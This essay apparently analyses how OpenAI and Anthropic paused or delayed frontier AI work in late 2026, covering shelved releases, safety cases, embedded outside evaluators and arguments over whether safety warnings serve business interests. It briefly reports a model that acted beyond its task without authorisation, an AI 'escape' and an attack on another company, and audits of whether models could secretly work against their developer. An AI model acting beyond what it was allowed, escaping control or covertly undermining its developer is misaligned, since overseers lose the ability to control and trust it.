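At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who is responsible for OpenAI's safety systems, said the model hadn't met the requirements for staying within its task, getting authorisation for its actions and communicating with the user. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026), she said the model had become worse in two respects.

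Business customers would soon have noticed these faults in an agent with access to their accounts. Shelving GPT-6.1 was a sacrifice, but a company interested only in profit might well have done the same, much as a carmaker delays a model with bad brakes. Shelving the model is therefore weaker evidence of concern for outsiders than the decision to stop training, which customers can't see.

### A delay without an incident

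Anthropic's delay in November is harder to explain by fear. The company postponed pretraining from November to January. In this long first stage of training, a model learns from vast amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted better alignment and security for the model before training it, and that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents".

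Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment. That is almost as many people as Glass.ai counted on Anthropic's entire safety staff in March. Anthropic says that count was too low, and the staff has probably grown since, but the move shows that a headcount can quickly go out of date.

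Anthropic's own policy didn't require any of this, because the company was in a close race and had made no specific commitment for that situation. Conviction seems the simplest explanation, but there are others. Anthropic spent part of the delay protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them would have its most valuable product, so the company benefits from better security whatever it thinks about catastrophes. Its main rival had also just slowed down, which made it less risky for Anthropic to do the same. Only Anthropic knows whether it would really have been ready to start in November.

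A pause is weaker evidence of a developer's motives when it follows a frightening incident, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a developer cares only about profit or that it also cares about harm to outsiders. After an incident, the profit-seeking developer pauses with a probability of 60% and the other with a probability of 90%. Seeing a pause should then raise the observer's belief that the developer cares about outsiders from 50% to only 60%, because either type would probably have paused. If no incident has occurred and the probabilities are 10% and 40%, a pause should raise that belief to 80%. For the same reason, Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence about motives than OpenAI's pauses, if one believes Amodei that there was no incident.

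Within about ten weeks, OpenAI had an attack on another company, a more dangerous model, angry governments, resignations and a second escape. All of these would push a company in the same direction, so separating their effects would require a case in which only one had changed, such as a developer that faced an investigation but had no accidents.

### What continued after the pauses

Pauses are temporary, so permanent changes may better show what a company is willing to give up for safety. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error.) The aim is to produce a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

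By November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases and had cut its frontier training off from the live internet. The company writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before outsiders get access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI built a system that can stop its research models within 35 seconds of a command.

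etnet reports that an OpenAI employee who works on the safety of agents described the preceding months as hell for the company's safety teams and said he had missed his sister's wedding. Longer hours for existing staff are also a form of investment, but they would not show up clearly in a headcount, and a company probably can't keep them up for long.

Almost all of this information comes from OpenAI itself, so its agreement to admit outside evaluators is especially important. On September 12, Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, as Anthropic had already pledged to do. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, for example, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether anyone would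 notice.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that OpenAI's agreements with evaluators are useful but deliver less than Altman pledged. The evaluators get access to some internal resources, depending on what each assessment needs, but not as much access as an employee. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. The accord may therefore have had some effect despite having no penalties, but it also gave OpenAI a lower standard to meet.

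### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Anthropic's pledge came with "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that Amodei published on September 12. According to the news agency ANI, he called for evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic could do only the first of these by itself, and it committed to that. Amodei announced the six-week delay on November 30, in the second part of the essay.

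On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI suggested defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It published perplexity figures for its own models despite their value to competitors.

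Critics suspect that such proposals are good for business. Some think that talk of extinction is advertising, because it implies that AI systems are capable enough to be useful to companies. Others think it distracts from problems such as plagiarism and water use. The most common suspicion is that the proposals are an attempt at regulatory capture.

Scott Alexander, who has written about AI risk for years, rejects all of these theories in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He points out that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Conversely, Yann LeCun, one of the three best-known pioneers of modern AI, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

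Alexander also shows that some of the warnings are older than OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he was discussing the danger with other people worried about AI. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which safety would suffer, and hoped the companies could cooperate. He is very unlikely to have invented this concern to help a share offering nine years later.

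Some people have also given up or risked a lot of money for their beliefs. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Their sincerity is hard to doubt, but it is weak evidence about the companies they left. If the most worried employees resign, those who remain may be less willing to object. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic until February 2026, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most".

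A founder also has to contend with colleagues who have different convictions. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account of a 2017 presentation at OpenAI, where an adviser hired by Amodei suggested a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race. The adviser recalled that Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise money and win. Nine years later, Brockman signed a proposal for common limits. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or OpenAI may have found that limits suit it better now that it has more to lose.

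Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, told Tom's Hardware that many people in the industry sincerely hold these views about safety, but he still doesn't want the companies to form "a safety cartel". He thinks they are vulnerable because they have many users but little to protect them from cheaper competitors. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were just over four months behind the best closed American ones. Many of the open models are Chinese, and in July OpenAI and Anthropic were warning American policymakers about them.

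Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, calls it "very suspicious timing" to ask for a slowdown just as these models undercut American prices. She thinks the companies are worried about both safety and their business. Alexander's evidence that Amodei believed in the danger long before it could make him money is consistent with her view, because a sincere person can still prefer the solution that hurts his own company least.

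A developer's support for a policy says more about its motives when the policy would restrict the developer itself. A ban on open-weight models would remove competitors without restricting OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, so their support for one would reveal little about their motives. A limit on capability would stop the leaders first and give their rivals time to catch up. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would not propose such a limit, unless it expected the required safeguards to cost more than its smaller rivals could afford.
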